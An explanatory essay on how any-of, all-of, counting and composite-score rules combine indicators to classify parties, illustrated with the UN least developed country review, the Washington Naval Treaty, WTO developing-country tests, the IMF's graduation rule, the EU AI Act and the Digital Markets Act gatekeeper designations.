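# Any-of, all-of and composite scoring rules for classifying treaty parties

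## How several indicators become one classification

Treaties and international bodies often sort states or firms into classes that carry different duties or benefits. Most use several indicators for each candidate, so they need a rule for combining these into one classification. Two bodies with the same data but different rules can reach opposite results.

A country's classification can depend on how many tests the rule requires it to pass. In *The 2024 triennial review of the list of least developed countries* (2024), the UN Committee for Development Policy assessed 45 poor countries against three tests for leaving that list. Being on the list brings aid and trade benefits. The tests are income of at least $1,306 a head, a score of at least 66 on the human assets index (health and education), and a score of 32 or less on the economic and environmental vulnerability index. Rwanda had $843,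 66.8 and 28.2, so it failed only the income test. The Committee requires two passes, so Rwanda met the criteria for the first time. It would also have met them under a rule that required one pass, but not under a rule that required all three. By a count from the Committee's table, 24 of the 45 countries pass at least one test, 15 pass at least two, and 4 pass all three.

Each quantity in this example is an indicator, which is one measured thing about a state, firm, product or model. A threshold is the value at which an indicator counts as met. It can be a floor, like the $1,306, or a ceiling, like the 32 on vulnerability. A tier is a class of parties with the same duties or rights; in Rwanda's case it is the group of countries that qualify to leave the list. The combination rule determines whether a party is in the tier, based on its results on the indicators.

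### Four families of rule

Under an any-of rule, meeting one threshold is enough. Under an all-of rule a party must meet every threshold, and lawyers call such criteria cumulative. A counting rule fixes a number, such as two of three. These three families share one formula. Let m₁ be 1 if the party meets the first threshold and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the others up to mₙ. The number of thresholds met is then

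c = m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

and the party belongs in the tier when c ≥ k. Any-of is the case k = 1, all-of is k = n, and two-of-three is k = 2 with n = 3. Raising k can only shrink the tier, which is why the counts above fall from 24 to 15 to 4.

Poverty researchers use the same notation. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, count a person as poor if they fall short in at least k dimensions, such as health or schooling. They call this the union method when k = 1 and the intersection method when k equals the number of dimensions. According to *Counting Approaches*, researchers have mostly chosen the union method or an intermediate value of k, and rarely the intersection method. Engineers face the same choice when they combine yes-or-no reports from several sensors. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*,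 list OR, AND, majority voting and k-out-of-n among the standard rules.

The fourth family is the composite score. It puts each indicator on a common scale, giving values s₁ to sₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The indicator weights sum to 1, and a party belongs in the tier when its composite score S reaches a cut-off C. Unlike a count of thresholds met, the composite score reflects how far a party lies above or below each threshold, so a high value on one indicator can compensate for a low value on another.

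The table applies all four families to four countries from the 2024 review. "In" means that the country qualifies to leave the list. The score in the last column is illustrative, and the UN does not use it. It is the unweighted average of the ratios of each value to its threshold (inverted for vulnerability, where lower is better), with a cut-off of 1.

| Country | Income per head | Human assets | Vulnerability | Any-of | Two-of-three | All-of | Illustrative score |
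|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | $1,590 | 77.8 | 24.1 | In | In | In | 1.24: in |
| Rwanda | $843 | 66.8 | 28.2 | In | In | Out | 0.93: out |
| Timor-Leste | $2,314 | 65.6 | 41.3 | In | Out | Out | 1.18: in |
| Burundi | $298 | 45.5 | 37.3 | Out | Out | Out | 0.59: out |

Rwanda ranks above Timor-Leste under the counting rule but below it under the score. Timor-Leste meets only one threshold, but its income is 1.77 times the required level, which more than offsets its high vulnerability. Rwanda meets two thresholds, but by margins too small to offset its low income.

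The score also depends on the choice of scale. If the same calculation uses the logarithm of income instead of income, Timor-Leste falls to 0.95 and Rwanda rises to 1.03, so the two swap again. Counting rules avoid this problem because, as Alkire and Foster point out, a person's status stays the same when the analyst rescales an indicator and its threshold together. The choice of scale matters most for quantities that differ between parties by factors of thousands, where logarithmic and linear scales are equally defensible.

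The weighted count falls between the count and the composite. It adds up the weights of the thresholds a party meets and ignores how far the party is above or below each threshold. Jones (2022), in *Extending multidimensional poverty identification*, writes it as w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ ≥ C. Equal weights of 1/n and a cut-off of k/n produce the ordinary k-of-n rule, and unequal weights often do too. One of his examples has five indicators with weights of 0.179, 0.156, 0.222, 0.235 and 0.207 and a cut-off of 0.684. Any four of them reach the cut-off and no three do, so the rule is equivalent to four-of-five, or equal weights with a cut-off of 0.8. Negotiators could therefore spend a long time on weights like these without changing any party's classification.

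### Nested rules

Drafters can put one rule inside another. With three indicators A, B and C, for example, the rule could be "(A or B) and C". A state then qualifies if it meets C and at least one of A and B. A state that meets A and B but not C does not qualify, even though it meets two of the three thresholds. If the brackets move to give "A or (B and C)", a state that meets A alone qualifies. Treaty prose has no brackets, so the text has to make the grouping clear in some other way.

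The UN list applies a two-of-three count to criteria that include two composite scores. The human assets index combines six indicators, including child mortality and adult literacy, and the vulnerability index combines eight. Within each index, a strong result on one indicator can offset a weak result on another, but the count does not allow one index to offset the other.

Another example is the draft AI treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which covers a networked cluster of AI chips if it meets at least one of three tests of connection and at least one of two tests of size. Chips count as a networked cluster if they share a site, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to run workloads together. The cluster is large enough if either its computing capacity or its memory exceeds that of 16 Nvidia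 H100s, which are widely used AI chips.

No weighted count can express a rule that requires at least one indicator from each of two groups when each group has two or more indicators. Jones shows the difficulty with two housing indicators, each weighted 1/4, and three indicators of household goods, each weighted 1/6. A cut-off of 5/12 admits one from each group, but it also admits both housing indicators with no household goods. A cut-off above 1/2 excludes that case but requires at least three indicators in total. Changing the weights does not help. Suppose a rule requires at least one of A₁ and A₂ and at least one of B₁ and B₂, and the cut-off is C. The pairs A₁B₁ and A₂B₂ must each reach C, so the four weights sum to at least 2C. But the pairs A₁A₂ and B₁B₂ must each fall below C, so the same four weights sum to less than 2C, which is a contradiction.

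Simpler nested rules can be written as weighted scores. For example, "(A or B) and C" works with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 and a cut-off of 3/4. For the rest, Jones proposes listing the smallest combinations of indicators that suffice. In this form, two-of-three becomes "A and B, or A and C, or B and C". Such a list can grow long, but it leaves no doubt about which parties qualify.

### Entry and exit

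Every entry rule implies an exit rule, and the two usually differ. If a party must meet all three thresholds to enter, it stops qualifying when it misses any one of them. In general, a party stops satisfying a k-of-n rule once it misses n − k + 1 thresholds. With three indicators, that means one miss under all-of, three under any-of and two under two-of-three, which is the only one of these rules where the number of thresholds met to enter equals the number missed to exit.

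A regime can deliberately depart from this mirror image. To join the list of least developed countries, a country must meet all three criteria of low income, weak human assets and high vulnerability. To leave, it must normally overcome two of them. A country that overcomes exactly one therefore keeps its current status, whether it is on or off the list. UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, explains in its 2024 *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* that the asymmetry is intended to keep countries from moving in and out of the category because of short-term fluctuations.

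The group of listed countries that meet neither the entry rule nor the exit rule can be large. Drabo and Guillaumont report in *Prospects of Graduation for Least Developed Countries* that at the 2015 review, 31 of the 48 listed countries no longer met all three entry criteria, up from 26 of 49 in 2012. By their account, ten listed countries had qualified to leave at least once by then, so about 21 could neither have joined the list again nor left it. The counting rule does not explain all of this, because the UN also makes each exit threshold more demanding than the matching entry threshold. A country can therefore fail the entry test on an indicator without yet passing the exit test on it. The published totals do not separate the effect of the counting rule from the effect of the thresholds.

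### Units, burdens and benefits

A rule may classify something other than the party that bears the duties. The UN list classifies states, the Basel scores for global banks classify firms, and many arms and trade agreements classify products. Most proposals for AI treaties classify AI models or the computing runs that produce them, even though only states would sign.

Classifying states rather than models takes an extra step, which is deciding how to combine a state's models into a single figure. Suppose one state trains a single very large model and another trains a hundred models with a hundredth of the computation each. The two states use the same total computation, but they differ greatly in the size of their largest model and in the number of models they train. A treaty could use any of these figures as an indicator, and the choice would settle some classifications before any combination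 rule was applied.

Parties also want different things from a rule depending on what the tier brings. If it gives them benefits, they have reason to want easy entry and late exit. Drabo and Guillaumont report that some departing least developed countries mostly feared and resisted leaving in the 2000s, but that attitudes improved after a UN conference in 2011. The governments of Cambodia, Djibouti and Senegal were committed to leaving when the UN Committee for Development Policy recommended in 2024 that they do so, and all three asked for five years to prepare. The Committee recommended the same for Tuvalu in 2012 and Kiribati in 2018, but the UN's Economic and Social Council has repeatedly put off considering both cases. This power to depart from a rule's result by judgement or political decision is called an override.

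When a tier imposes burdens, the incentives reverse. A state that hopes to avoid inspections should prefer an all-of rule, since missing a single threshold keeps it out, while a state that hopes for aid should prefer an any-of rule. A slow exit helps the state receiving aid but prolongs inspections for the other. A country must consent to joining the list of least developed countries, though not to leaving it, and this causes the UN little difficulty because few governments need persuading to accept benefits. In a regime that imposes burdens, the same consent requirement would let the states the regime was designed to cover decline the classification. If a tier brought both inspections and access to technology, each state's preferred rule would depend on which it valued more.

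### Capability tiers and training compute

A tiered AI treaty would group states into capability tiers by how advanced their AI systems or resources are, and states in the same tier would have the same treaty duties. No such treaty is in force. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that most rely on one indicator, the training compute of an AI model.

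Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The totals are so large that proposals write them as powers of ten, where each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation. The thresholds for regulating models that Scholefield and colleagues report range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

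Compute can serve as an indicator because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, a pattern known as scaling laws, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Compute is also easier to detect and count than an idea or a dataset because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain.

The case against using a compute threshold alone is also fairly strong. Scaling laws are observed patterns that may not hold. Researchers disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also later refinement and the computation a model uses when it answers questions. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models over time. One proposal would have states review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers argue for revising it every couple of months.

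Some researchers want thresholds that draw on several metrics, but metrics other than training compute also have faults. A model's design is hard to quantify, there is no standard measure of training data quality, and developers cannot reliably predict capabilities before training. PauseAI, a campaign group, nonetheless proposes using a model's number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) and its expected capabilities alongside training compute. A treaty that did the same would have to state whether meeting one of the three criteria is enough.

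## Rules under which one indicator is enough

Any-of rules are easy to spot in a legal text because the drafter puts "or" between two criteria or writes "any of the following" above a list. Arms-control negotiators used such rules a century ago, and trade officials, lenders and AI regulators have used them since.

### Tonnage or guns in the Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end a race to build battleships. Its strictest limits applied to capital ships. For vessels built from then on, a capital ship was any warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. Displacement is the weight of water a floating ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight.

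The definition mattered because each country had a fixed tonnage allowance for capital ships. The United States and the British Empire could replace theirs up to 525,000 tons each, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, so the largest allowance came to 15 ships of the maximum size and the smallest to five. A cruiser of 10,500 tons would have counted against the allowance, so a navy had little reason to build one.

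Battleships exceeded both thresholds. Only the tonnage threshold covered a large ship with lighter guns, such as a 15,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. Small ships with heavy guns, such as the monitors that navies used to bombard coasts, were covered only by the gun threshold. The best-known warship of that sort was *Deutschland*, launched in 1931 by Germany, which had not signed the treaty. It carried 11-inch guns on a nominal 10,000 tons, so on its declared weight only its guns would have made it a capital ship. In the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, negotiators kept the "or" but put ships of up to 8,000 tons with guns above 8 inches into a separate subcategory.

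If the definition had used "and" instead of "or", it would have excluded both kinds of ship. A separate article also helped close the gap by barring countries from acquiring any warship over 10,000 tons that was neither a capital ship nor an aircraft carrier. The negotiators were less careful with carriers, for which they used an all-of definition that required a ship to exceed 10,000 tons and have carrying aircraft as its only purpose. Smaller carriers therefore escaped the limits until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 dropped the tonnage requirement.

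The 1922 treaty set no total for cruisers. A country could build as many as it could afford, provided that none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried guns above 8 inches. All five signatories built cruisers close to both limits, which historians call treaty cruisers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, gives Italy's *Bolzano* as an example. The negotiators chose the thresholds to mark where the capital ship began, but naval designers used them as a specification for the cruiser. In 1930 the London treaty put totals on the cruisers of the three largest navies. It also applied the any-of form to submarines. Under that clause, which appears in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, no party could acquire a submarine that exceeded 2,000 tons or carried a gun above 5.1 inches, except for up to three boats of no more than 2,800 tons.

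How ships were measured mattered almost as much as the thresholds. The negotiators in Washington settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, ammunition and stores on board but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A navy that planned to cross oceans had to carry more fuel than one that stayed in the Mediterranean, so counting fuel would have left it less weight for guns and armour. According to the blog Naval Gazing, no ship was ever in this condition, but the measure was a useful compromise that made for a more even fight between an American ship and an Italian one. Cheating was still extensive, and the blog describes Japan's *Mogami* class as probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit.

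### Four tests at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives developing countries "special and differential treatment", such as more time to comply with a rule or exemption from part of it. According to the United States' *US Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the WTO's agreements contain 157 such provisions, and members decide for themselves whether they are developing. The agreements recognise only one further category, the least developed countries.

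In 2019 the United States asked the WTO's General Council to restrict this right. Under the draft decision in the United States' *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO* (2019), a member would give up special treatment in current and future negotiations if it fell into any of four categories:

- it belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, or has begun the process of joining;
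- it belongs to the G20, a group of large economies;
- the World Bank has classified it as "high income" for three years running;
- it has accounted for at least 0.5% of world trade in goods for three years running.

The three-year conditions were added in November 2019. *Which WTO Members Are Covered* (2019), by the South Centre, a think tank of developing-country governments, used the February 2019 version, which lacked these conditions. By a count from its tables, 33 members that called themselves developing met at least one test, and just over half of those met only one.

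| Test | Developing members that met this test alone |
|---|---|
| OECD member or applicant | Colombia, Costa Rica |
| G20 member | None |
| High income | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahrain, Barbados, Brunei, Kuwait, Macao, Oman, Panama, Qatar, Seychelles, Trinidad and Tobago, Uruguay |
| 0.5% of world trade in goods | Malaysia, Thailand, Viet Nam |

The other 16 met two or more tests, so a two-of-four rule would have roughly halved the group. Only South Korea met all four, and it would have been the only developing member left under an all-of rule. The South Centre also lists the Philippines, although its own table puts that country's share of trade at 0.45%, just under the threshold.

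The G20 test added no countries, because every developing member of the G20 also met another test. Deleting the trade test alone would have released only Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam. Deleting both would also have released Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Both tests largely reflect the size of an economy, so these five countries met both, and either one was enough to cover them.

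India's complaint was largely about size. In its December 2019 statement to the General Council, *Procedures to strengthen the negotiating function of the WTO*, India called the parameters arbitrary and argued that many had nothing to do with development. By its own figures, India had about 35.6% of the world's poor and an income of about $2,500 per person. The trade data lend some support to this objection. India's share of world trade was 2.09% and Singapore's was 1.96%, although India had more than 200 times as many people.

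India also had a legal objection that changing the indicators would not have resolved. It regarded special treatment as a treaty right for which it had already given concessions in return, and pointed out that rich countries kept flexibilities of their own, including for farm subsidies. It could accept members giving up special treatment voluntarily, but not having to prove their need case by case. China, India, South Africa and Venezuela had taken a similar line in a joint paper that February. *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (Raja, 2019) reported that they considered self-declaration a fundamental rule of the WTO and the most appropriate way of classifying members. The South Centre's *Systemic implications of US proposal* (2019) added that some of the tests had nothing to do with trade, which is a fair criticism of OECD and G20 membership but not of trade share.

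The American reply concentrated on China. In *Statement As Delivered by Ambassador Dennis Shea*, Shea (2020), the US ambassador to the WTO, observed that China's income per head had risen from nearly 20% below Kenya's in 1995 to nearly four times Kenya's, yet China still claimed the right to seek the same flexibilities. This is a good reason to distinguish China from Kenya, but it concerns income per head, and China met the G20 and trade tests, not the income test.

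The WTO decides by consensus, and a University of Adelaide policy brief describes the resulting deadlock. Without a WTO decision, Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica announced between March 2019 and March 2020 that they would forgo special treatment in current and future negotiations, while continuing to call themselves developing. All four had met at least one of the tests. China made a similar announcement in September 2025 and also kept its developing-country status, according to TRT World's *China forgoes ‘developing country’ perks at WTO to bolster global trade*. The United States regards China's pledge as conditional and incomplete.

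The dispute over eligibility was still open in late 2026. In March the United States wrote that the criteria need not be those of 2019, and proposed a hybrid in which some tests would apply across all agreements and negotiators could add others for a particular agreement. It thought extra criteria would probably be necessary, for example, in a negotiation where the main producers are lower-middle-income countries. Members were aiming for some kind of outcome at the 2028 ministerial conference, but Trade β Blog judged in October, in *WTO REFORM* (2026), that they were more realistically keeping the discussion going until progress became politically possible. Members did agree on changes to how special treatment works in some agreements. The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) describes a further meeting on such changes on 26 November,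 which covered import restrictions and customs valuation, and does not mention eligibility.

### Income or market access at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps a list of poor countries that may borrow from it at low or zero interest. A country can leave the list either by reaching a high enough income per person or by gaining lasting access to international capital markets, where governments borrow from private lenders. It cannot leave by either route while it has serious short-term vulnerabilities, such as a high risk of debt distress.

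The rule is therefore "(income or market access) and no serious vulnerability", an any-of rule with a veto. Three yes-or-no conditions can occur in eight combinations. A country could leave the list in six of them without the veto, but only three with it. An all-of rule requiring high income, market access and no serious vulnerability would allow only one. These counts are not probabilities, because some combinations are more common than others.

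High income and market access make sense as alternatives because either suggests that a country can manage without subsidised loans. The veto deals with a danger that both may fail to reveal, since a government may have sold bonds for years and still be close to losing its lenders. Keeping a country on the list for a few more years costs some subsidy, but removing it just before a crisis could do the country far more harm. The veto is part of the rule, unlike an override, although a word like "serious" leaves a good deal to judgement.

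A similar veto would have met much of India's practical objection at the WTO by letting members below a set income per head keep special treatment, whatever their share of world trade. The United States would probably have refused, given its concern about lower-middle-income countries that dominate production in a sector.

### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". These are models that can perform many different tasks and whose capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. Under Article 51, as adopted in June 2024, a model qualifies in either of two ways. It can have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the European Commission can decide that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

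If a developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can accept or reject the argument, so crossing the threshold shifts the burden of proof to the developer but does not quite settle the classification.

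When the Commission considers designating a model itself, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII. There are seven:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations of capability;
- reach in the EU market, with a high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
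- the number of registered end-users.

The annex does not weight its criteria or state how many a model must meet, so the Commission could rely mainly on one of them or on a mixture. Article 51 is therefore an any-of rule in form, but only the compute presumption works as a threshold that a developer can check in advance. The rest is left to the Commission's discretion, so it can include models below 10²⁵ FLOP, and it can exclude models above that level if the developer successfully uses its right of reply.

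*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends a similar arrangement, in which a compute threshold serves as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Compute suits this role because a regulator can estimate it before training and verify it afterwards.

Annex XIII also covers how many people and businesses depend on a model, which compute does not measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise gives computing cost and number of users as examples of what a threshold can measure. It advises lawmakers to keep a way to replace the metric as technology changes, as well as to update the threshold's value. Article 51 partly provides for this by allowing the Commission to amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators through secondary legislation.

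A rule that joins indicators with "or" gives much less guidance when it sets no values for them. Pistillo and colleagues quote a 2024 draft AI law by Chinese scholars that singles out foundation models, general-purpose models on which developers build other products, once they reach "a certain level". The draft lists computing power, number of parameters and extent of use as example measures. A developer could not tell from this wording what level would bring its model under the law, or whether reaching it on one measure would be enough.

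### When one indicator should decide

The main argument for an any-of rule is that different indicators can measure separate sources of the same concern. A heavy gun made even a small ship dangerous, while a large ship with lighter guns still had room for speed, armour and endurance. Similarly, an AI model may cause widespread harm because it is unusually capable or because a very large number of people use it. If either property is enough for concern, a rule that requires both will leave out parties that belong in the tier.

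Any-of rules also need less evidence to place a party in a tier. An inspector who had measured an 11-inch gun did not need the ship's weight to classify it. Under an all-of rule, the inspector would have needed both measurements, and a country could have delayed the classification by concealing one. Any-of rules lose this advantage in showing that a party is outside the tier, because that requires a reading on every indicator.

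The main argument against these rules is that one badly chosen indicator can decide a party's classification, however well the others work. The income test at the WTO would have ended special treatment for Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados and Seychelles, none of which came near the trade threshold. The United States' *US WTO Reform Paper* (2025) objects to preferential treatment for "significant players in the trading system", a description that hardly fits these three. The 2019 draft offers a better defence of the income test, because it aims to reserve special treatment for members with the greatest difficulty integrating into world trade, and a small rich country may have no such difficulty.

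That defence makes India harder to classify. India's share of trade makes it a significant player, but it could still have more difficulty than most in meeting new obligations because so many of its people are poor. The American tests served two aims, and India belonged in the tier under one but arguably not under the other. An any-of rule can't settle such a conflict because it includes every party that meets a threshold for either aim. The parties therefore need to agree on the aim before they agree on the list of indicators.

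Adding an indicator to an any-of rule can widen the tier but never narrow it, so negotiators can add a test to bring in one particular state without changing the result for anyone already included. India suspected something similar when it complained that the American draft targeted certain members. Negotiators can partly guard against this by listing, for each indicator, the parties that it alone brings in, as the table above does for the WTO tests. If an indicator has no parties listed, it is redundant for now. If the listed parties do not seem to belong in the tier, the indicator or its threshold needs to change.

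Drafters can limit the damage from a weak indicator without giving up the any-of form entirely. They can require a result to last, as the United States did with its three-year conditions. They can make the threshold a rebuttable presumption, as in the AI Act, or add a veto, as at the IMF. They can also attach a further condition to one route, as California's legislature did with SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill at first covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the version that passed also required the computing to have cost more than $100 million.

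Raising a threshold is simpler, but it works only if the indicator ranks the parties in roughly the right order. On the 2019 figures, a trade threshold of 1.5% would have released Malaysia, Thailand and Viet Nam and still covered China and India. It would not have resolved India's objection, because India's share of world trade was larger than Singapore's, and any trade threshold that covered Singapore would also have covered India. To cover Singapore but not India, negotiators would have needed a measure that took account of population, such as trade or income per head.

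## Rules under which every indicator must be met

Under an all-of rule, one low reading keeps a party out of the tier. India's trade share alone could not have placed it in a tier under such a rule, as it would have under the any-of rule proposed at the WTO. Drafters often soften the all-of rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires a company to meet several tests, but either turnover or market value can satisfy the financial one. The regulator can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds or exempt one that meets them.

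### The gatekeeper test in the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act is a 2022 EU law on the largest digital platforms. A company becomes a "gatekeeper" when the European Commission designates it for a service that businesses depend on to reach their customers. It then has six months to comply with the law's duties. For example, it needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from different services, and it may not stop sellers from offering other prices elsewhere.

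Article 3 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), as the Act is formally called, sets three criteria, and a company must meet all of them:

- it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market;
- it provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users;
- it has an entrenched and durable position, or will foreseeably have one in the near future.

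A core platform service is one of ten listed types, which include search engines, social networks, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants.

The three criteria contain no numbers, so a company could not easily tell from them whether it was a gatekeeper. Article 3(2) therefore sets numerical thresholds for each criterion. The law presumes that a company meeting all the thresholds also meets the criteria, much as the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

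| Letter | Condition | Criterion it supports |
|---|---|---|
| T | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years | Impact |
| V | Average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year | Impact |
| M | The same core platform service in at least three member states | Impact |
| E | At least 45 million monthly end users in the EU in the last financial year | Gateway |
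| B | At least 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year | Gateway |
| D | E and B both met in each of the last three financial years | Durable position |

As a formula, the presumption applies when

(T or V) and M and E and B and D

The official text lists turnover, "or" market value, "and" three member states in one long sentence, without the brackets. A reader could take this as "T or (V and M)", which would drop the three-country condition for any company with enough turnover. The General Court (2024), which hears challenges to Commission decisions, rejected this reading in a case brought by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It held that a company must provide the service in three member states whichever financial threshold it meets.

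The formula can also be shortened. The last financial year is one of the last three, so any service that satisfies D also satisfies E and B, and the whole test reduces to "(T or V) and M and D". Lawmakers had a reason to list the user numbers twice, since a service with 50 million users for a single year may be an important gateway without having a durable position. But two of the three cumulative criteria are not independent, because they rest on the same two measurements.

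ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion in 2020, 2021 and 2022, so it met the impact test only through its market value. According to *First DMA ruling*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, it was the only gatekeeper to qualify that way. If the legislators had written "and" instead of "or" between turnover and market value, TikTok would have fallen outside the presumption despite having 125 million users in the EU.

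### Where the designations depart from the figures

The thresholds have predicted most designations. In September 2023 the Commission named six gatekeepers for 22 services, and Wolters Kluwer's *A game of hide and seek* reports that all of these designations followed directly from the thresholds. The Commission has since added Booking.com and Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, and removed Facebook Marketplace. That leaves seven gatekeepers and 23 services, of which only iPadOS was designated without meeting the thresholds.

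| Service | Met the figures? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Yes, through market value | Designated, September 2023 |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Yes | Not designated, February 2024 |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Yes | Not designated, February 2026 |
| iPadOS | No | Designated, April 2024 |
| Facebook Marketplace | Yes at first, no for 2024 | Designated 2023, removed April 2025 |
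| Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure | No | Preliminary finding in favour of designation, June 2026 |

Apple and Microsoft notified the Commission of the four services in the second row, as the Act requires of any company whose services meet the figures. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission closes market investigations on Microsoft’s and Apple’s services* reports that the Commission investigated all four and decided against designation. Two years later, the Commission also decided against designating Apple Ads and Apple Maps, which Apple had notified, because it concluded that neither was an important gateway. The figures are therefore evidence that a company meets the criteria and do not replace them.

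At least six services passed every numerical condition and still failed the underlying test, probably because the conditions all measure absolute size. Bing can have 45 million users in the EU and still be a small search engine compared with Google's. A recital of the Act, which the General Court quotes, allows the Commission to consider how important a service is relative to the overall scale of such services, but none of the numerical conditions measures this. Requiring more indicators removes wrongly included parties only if the additional indicators measure something the others do not.

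Opera, a rival browser maker, has gone to court over the decision not to designate Edge, and Meta has challenged the designation of Marketplace and Messenger. Both cases were still pending when the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) came out in May.

By contrast, the Commission designated iPadOS even though it failed E, with slightly fewer than 45 million end users in the EU. The Commission found that iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users, that its number of end users was likely to increase, and that both groups would find it hard to leave. It thus allowed compensation between indicators, which the formula in Article 3(2) does not permit.

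The Commission could do this because Article 3(8) lets it designate a company that meets the three criteria even if it does not meet all the numerical thresholds. It may weigh some or all of seven kinds of evidence, including size, user numbers, the advantages that come from holding data, and the cost to users of switching. Strong evidence can therefore offset weak evidence within a criterion, but the company must still meet all three criteria, so a high market value cannot make it a gatekeeper if its service is not an important gateway.

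Under an all-of rule, failing one indicator is enough to end a classification, as happened with Marketplace. Meta told the Commission in March 2024 that it had removed business users from the service and restricted it to sales between consumers. The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and took it off the list, the first removal of its kind. It did not need to reconsider Meta's turnover or the number of people who used Marketplace, and it did not examine Meta's other argument, that the service was too small to be an important gateway.

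### The ByteDance judgment

ByteDance contested its designation on all three criteria, although it accepted that it met the numerical thresholds. The General Court dismissed the case in July 2024.

On impact, ByteDance argued that its EU turnover was low and that its market value came mainly from its business in China. The court answered that turnover and market value are alternatives. If falling short on turnover could defeat a presumption based on market value, a company would in effect have to meet both thresholds, which the wording rules out. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses the action brought by Bytedance (TikTok)* (2024), the court also thought that ByteDance's high global market value, together with its large number of EU users, reflected its financial capacity and its potential to earn money from those users.

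This is a reasonable defence of the "or". Turnover measures what a company already earns in the EU, while market value reflects what investors expect it to earn and what it can afford to buy. A young platform may have a high market value before it has much EU turnover. ByteDance still had a point that a global valuation is a rough measure of impact on one region, but the drafters accepted this because the number is easy to check.

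On the second criterion, ByteDance pointed out that many of its users also used other platforms and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook or Instagram. The court noted that TikTok had grown to half their size within a few years of its 2018 launch, and that young users spent more time on it than on other social networks. On the third criterion, ByteDance described itself as a challenger whose rivals had successfully copied its format. The court agreed that it had been a challenger in 2018, but found that TikTok had strengthened its position even after Meta and Alphabet launched competing services.

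The judgment also makes the presumption hard to rebut. A company may use non-numerical arguments if they relate directly to the thresholds, but it must do more than raise doubts and show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption is in question. ByteDance's appeal against the judgment was also pending in May 2026.

### Cloud services and AI assistants

The largest test of the Commission's power to designate companies below the numerical thresholds concerns cloud computing. The Commission opened investigations into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure in November 2025, and its preliminary view in June 2026 was that both should be designated. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* lists grounds including high switching costs, investment well ahead of competitors, and AI tools that have become a decisive factor when customers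 choose a cloud provider. At the end of November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* cited two unnamed people who expected the Commission to confirm the designations within weeks. Amazon maintains that competition in Europe is healthy, and Microsoft has complained that regulators are ignoring the growth of Google Cloud.

Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other services, so the financial conditions can hardly be the obstacle. They presumably fall short on user numbers. Someone who watches a film or books a train on a site that runs on Amazon's servers may never know that Amazon is involved. A count of monthly end users suits a social network much better than infrastructure that other businesses build on, and under an all-of rule one ill-suited indicator is enough to exclude a party. To remedy this, the drafters gave the Commission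 discretion, but using it takes time. A company that meets all the figures can expect a decision within 45 working days of submitting complete information, whereas the cloud investigations had lasted more than a year.

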